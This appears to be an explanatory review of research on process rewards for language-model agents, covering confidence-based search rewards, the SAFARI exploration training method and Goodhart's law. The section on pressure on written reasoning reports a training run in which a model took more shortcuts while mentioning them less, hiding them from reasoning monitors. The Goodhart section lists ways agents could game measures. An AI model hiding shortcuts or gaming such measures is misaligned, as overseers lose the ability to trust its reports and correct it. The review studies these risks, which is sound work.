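Suppose $b$ is 0.5. A model that proceeds without searching earns 0.4 if its expected accuracy is 0.9, but loses 0.2 if it is 0.3. A search that raises expected accuracy from 0.3 to 0.7 earns 0.4, even though the model is still far from certain. A search that raises it from 0.90 to 0.92 earns only 0.02.

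The process reward is the average of these scores over an attempt. It has a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the correct format.

On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 69.3% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for HiPRAG, the strongest rival. HiPRAG also rewards individual steps, but it treats a search as redundant if the model could have reached the same conclusion without it. The new model made 1.64 searches per question, 6.8% fewer than Sun and colleagues' own version of HiPRAG. It searched 21% less on simple questions and 7% more on questions that require several facts.

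The comparison with HiPRAG involves two different systems. Sun and colleagues' tests on a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, isolate the effect of the reward:

| Reward during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 61.2% |
| Plus the score for proceeding without a search | 63.4% |
| Plus the score for searches | 62.3% |
| Plus both scores | 65.9% |
| Both scores, using raw confidence instead of the fitted curve | 61.9% |
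| Both scores at double weight | 64.5% |

The rise from 61.2% to 65.9% is good evidence that the measure captures something useful, and nearly all of the gain disappears when raw confidence replaces the fitted curve. But the results don't include the spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The correctness test is also lenient, because it accepts any answer that contains the reference text. The same test supplies the training reward, so a model could increase its reward by naming several candidates.

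### Training an agent to explore

Guan and colleagues, whose exploration efficiency score was described earlier, also developed a training method called SAFARI. They found that agents trained in the usual way almost never explore. In the online shop, about 1% or less of the agents' actions were exploratory ones, such as opening the next page of results or going back. The human demonstrations used for training also contained almost none of these actions, because people who know where to click don't record detours.

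SAFARI starts with demonstrations by GPT-4o, which keeps its history as a tree with notes on abandoned branches. This format alone raised GPT-4o's average reward on the shopping task from 0.577 to 0.706. Because GPT-4o sometimes explored too much, Guan and colleagues penalized each step when choosing among its attempts, and they trained the smaller model only on successful attempts.

The second stage compares the smaller model's next action with GPT-4o's action in the same situation. Another model continues from each action several times, and training favours the action that leads to the higher average task reward. Training therefore favours going back a page only if it leads to a better purchase, not because it is exploration.

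| Environment | Llama 3.1 8B, best rival | Llama 3.1 8B, SAFARI | Mistral 7B, best rival | Mistral 7B, SAFARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.630 | 0.717 |
| Database queries | 0.674 | 0.726 | 0.596 | 0.706 |
| Science laboratory | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.537 | 0.588 |

In every case, SAFARI beat the agents it was compared with, by about 6% on average with Llama and 14% with Mistral. Those agents include some trained only on demonstrations, two that add reinforcement learning, and one that also learns from corrected mistakes.

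Better demonstrations may explain much of this improvement. When Guan and colleagues used the usual demonstrations but kept the rest of the method, the Llama agent scored only 0.657 in the shop, below the best rival. With the new demonstrations but no second stage, it scored 0.632. The second stage sharply reduced wasted exploration while the reward rose, so the improvement did not come from exploring more.

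Exploration also had drawbacks. On the 80 shopping tasks where the best rival had earned the full reward, SAFARI averaged 0.89, though almost any other agent would look worse on tasks selected for the rival's perfect scores. Over all 198 tasks, SAFARI averaged 0.72 compared with the rival's 0.70, but took a third more actions.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target. This happens because many kinds of behaviour can raise a measure, and only some of them improve the result.

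Choosing among finished runs is fairly safe. In FML-bench, reach had a 0.115 correlation with the final result. If both were normally distributed, picking the farthest-reaching of 100 runs would improve the expected result by 0.115 × 2.5, or about 0.29 standard deviations. This gain is small, and it depends on the correlation being real and the agents having had no incentive to increase their reach. Training for reach would create that incentive, and an agent could then pad its program with unused code. Such runs were rare when Zou and colleagues measured the correlation.

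Other measures have similar loopholes. An agent can raise its valid step ratio by making only trivial edits, and shorten its wasted tail by giving up early. It can also raise its score under Li and colleagues' formula for feedback control by breaking its program and promptly repairing it. Li and colleagues suggest using their stage scores to design training rewards, but warn that optimising the existing task reward harder may reinforce shortcuts.

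The two training methods reduce this risk in different ways. SAFARI ranks actions by the final task reward and uses the exploration score only for evaluation, so training does not directly reward inflating that score. Sun and colleagues train on their measure, which may be a weakness because the fitted curve stays fixed while the model changes. If training made the model more confident but no more accurate, the reward would rise for proceeding without a search and fall for searching.

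As a partial check for overconfidence after training, another model judged conclusions from 10,000 searches. Higher estimated reliability still went with higher accuracy. This is reassuring, but the sample leaves out the cases where overconfidence would do the most damage, which are those where the trained model chose not to search.

### Pressure on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a training run in which a process record, the model's written reasoning, could affect its reward.

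During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect fewer words about each shortcut rather than fewer shortcuts.

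In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the pressure suppressed such mentions. The run was small and was not part of training any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### From words to actions

The case applies most directly to measures that rely on an agent's own account, such as its stated intention to explore or the hypotheses in its journal, because the agent can change what it writes and still act the same way. Software that records every action will log a failed build or a repeated query whatever the agent writes, so the agent can avoid a penalty on those only by changing its behaviour.

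The new behaviour may not be better, though. An agent penalised for repeated queries might reword the same question, and one penalised for failed builds might avoid ambitious changes. An agent can also affect its stage scores by testing privately before it commits, because the scores depend on commits. Gemini's stored digest shows that even a measured running time can improve without real progress.

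The 61% and 36.4% are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a measure such as reach would become less useful under training. Testing that would take a separate experiment, in which researchers could train two copies of an agent, one with a bonus for reach, and ask people who don't know which is which to label the changes each one makes. If reach rose but the share of new methods didn't, the bonus would have taught the agent to move its embedding rather than explore.
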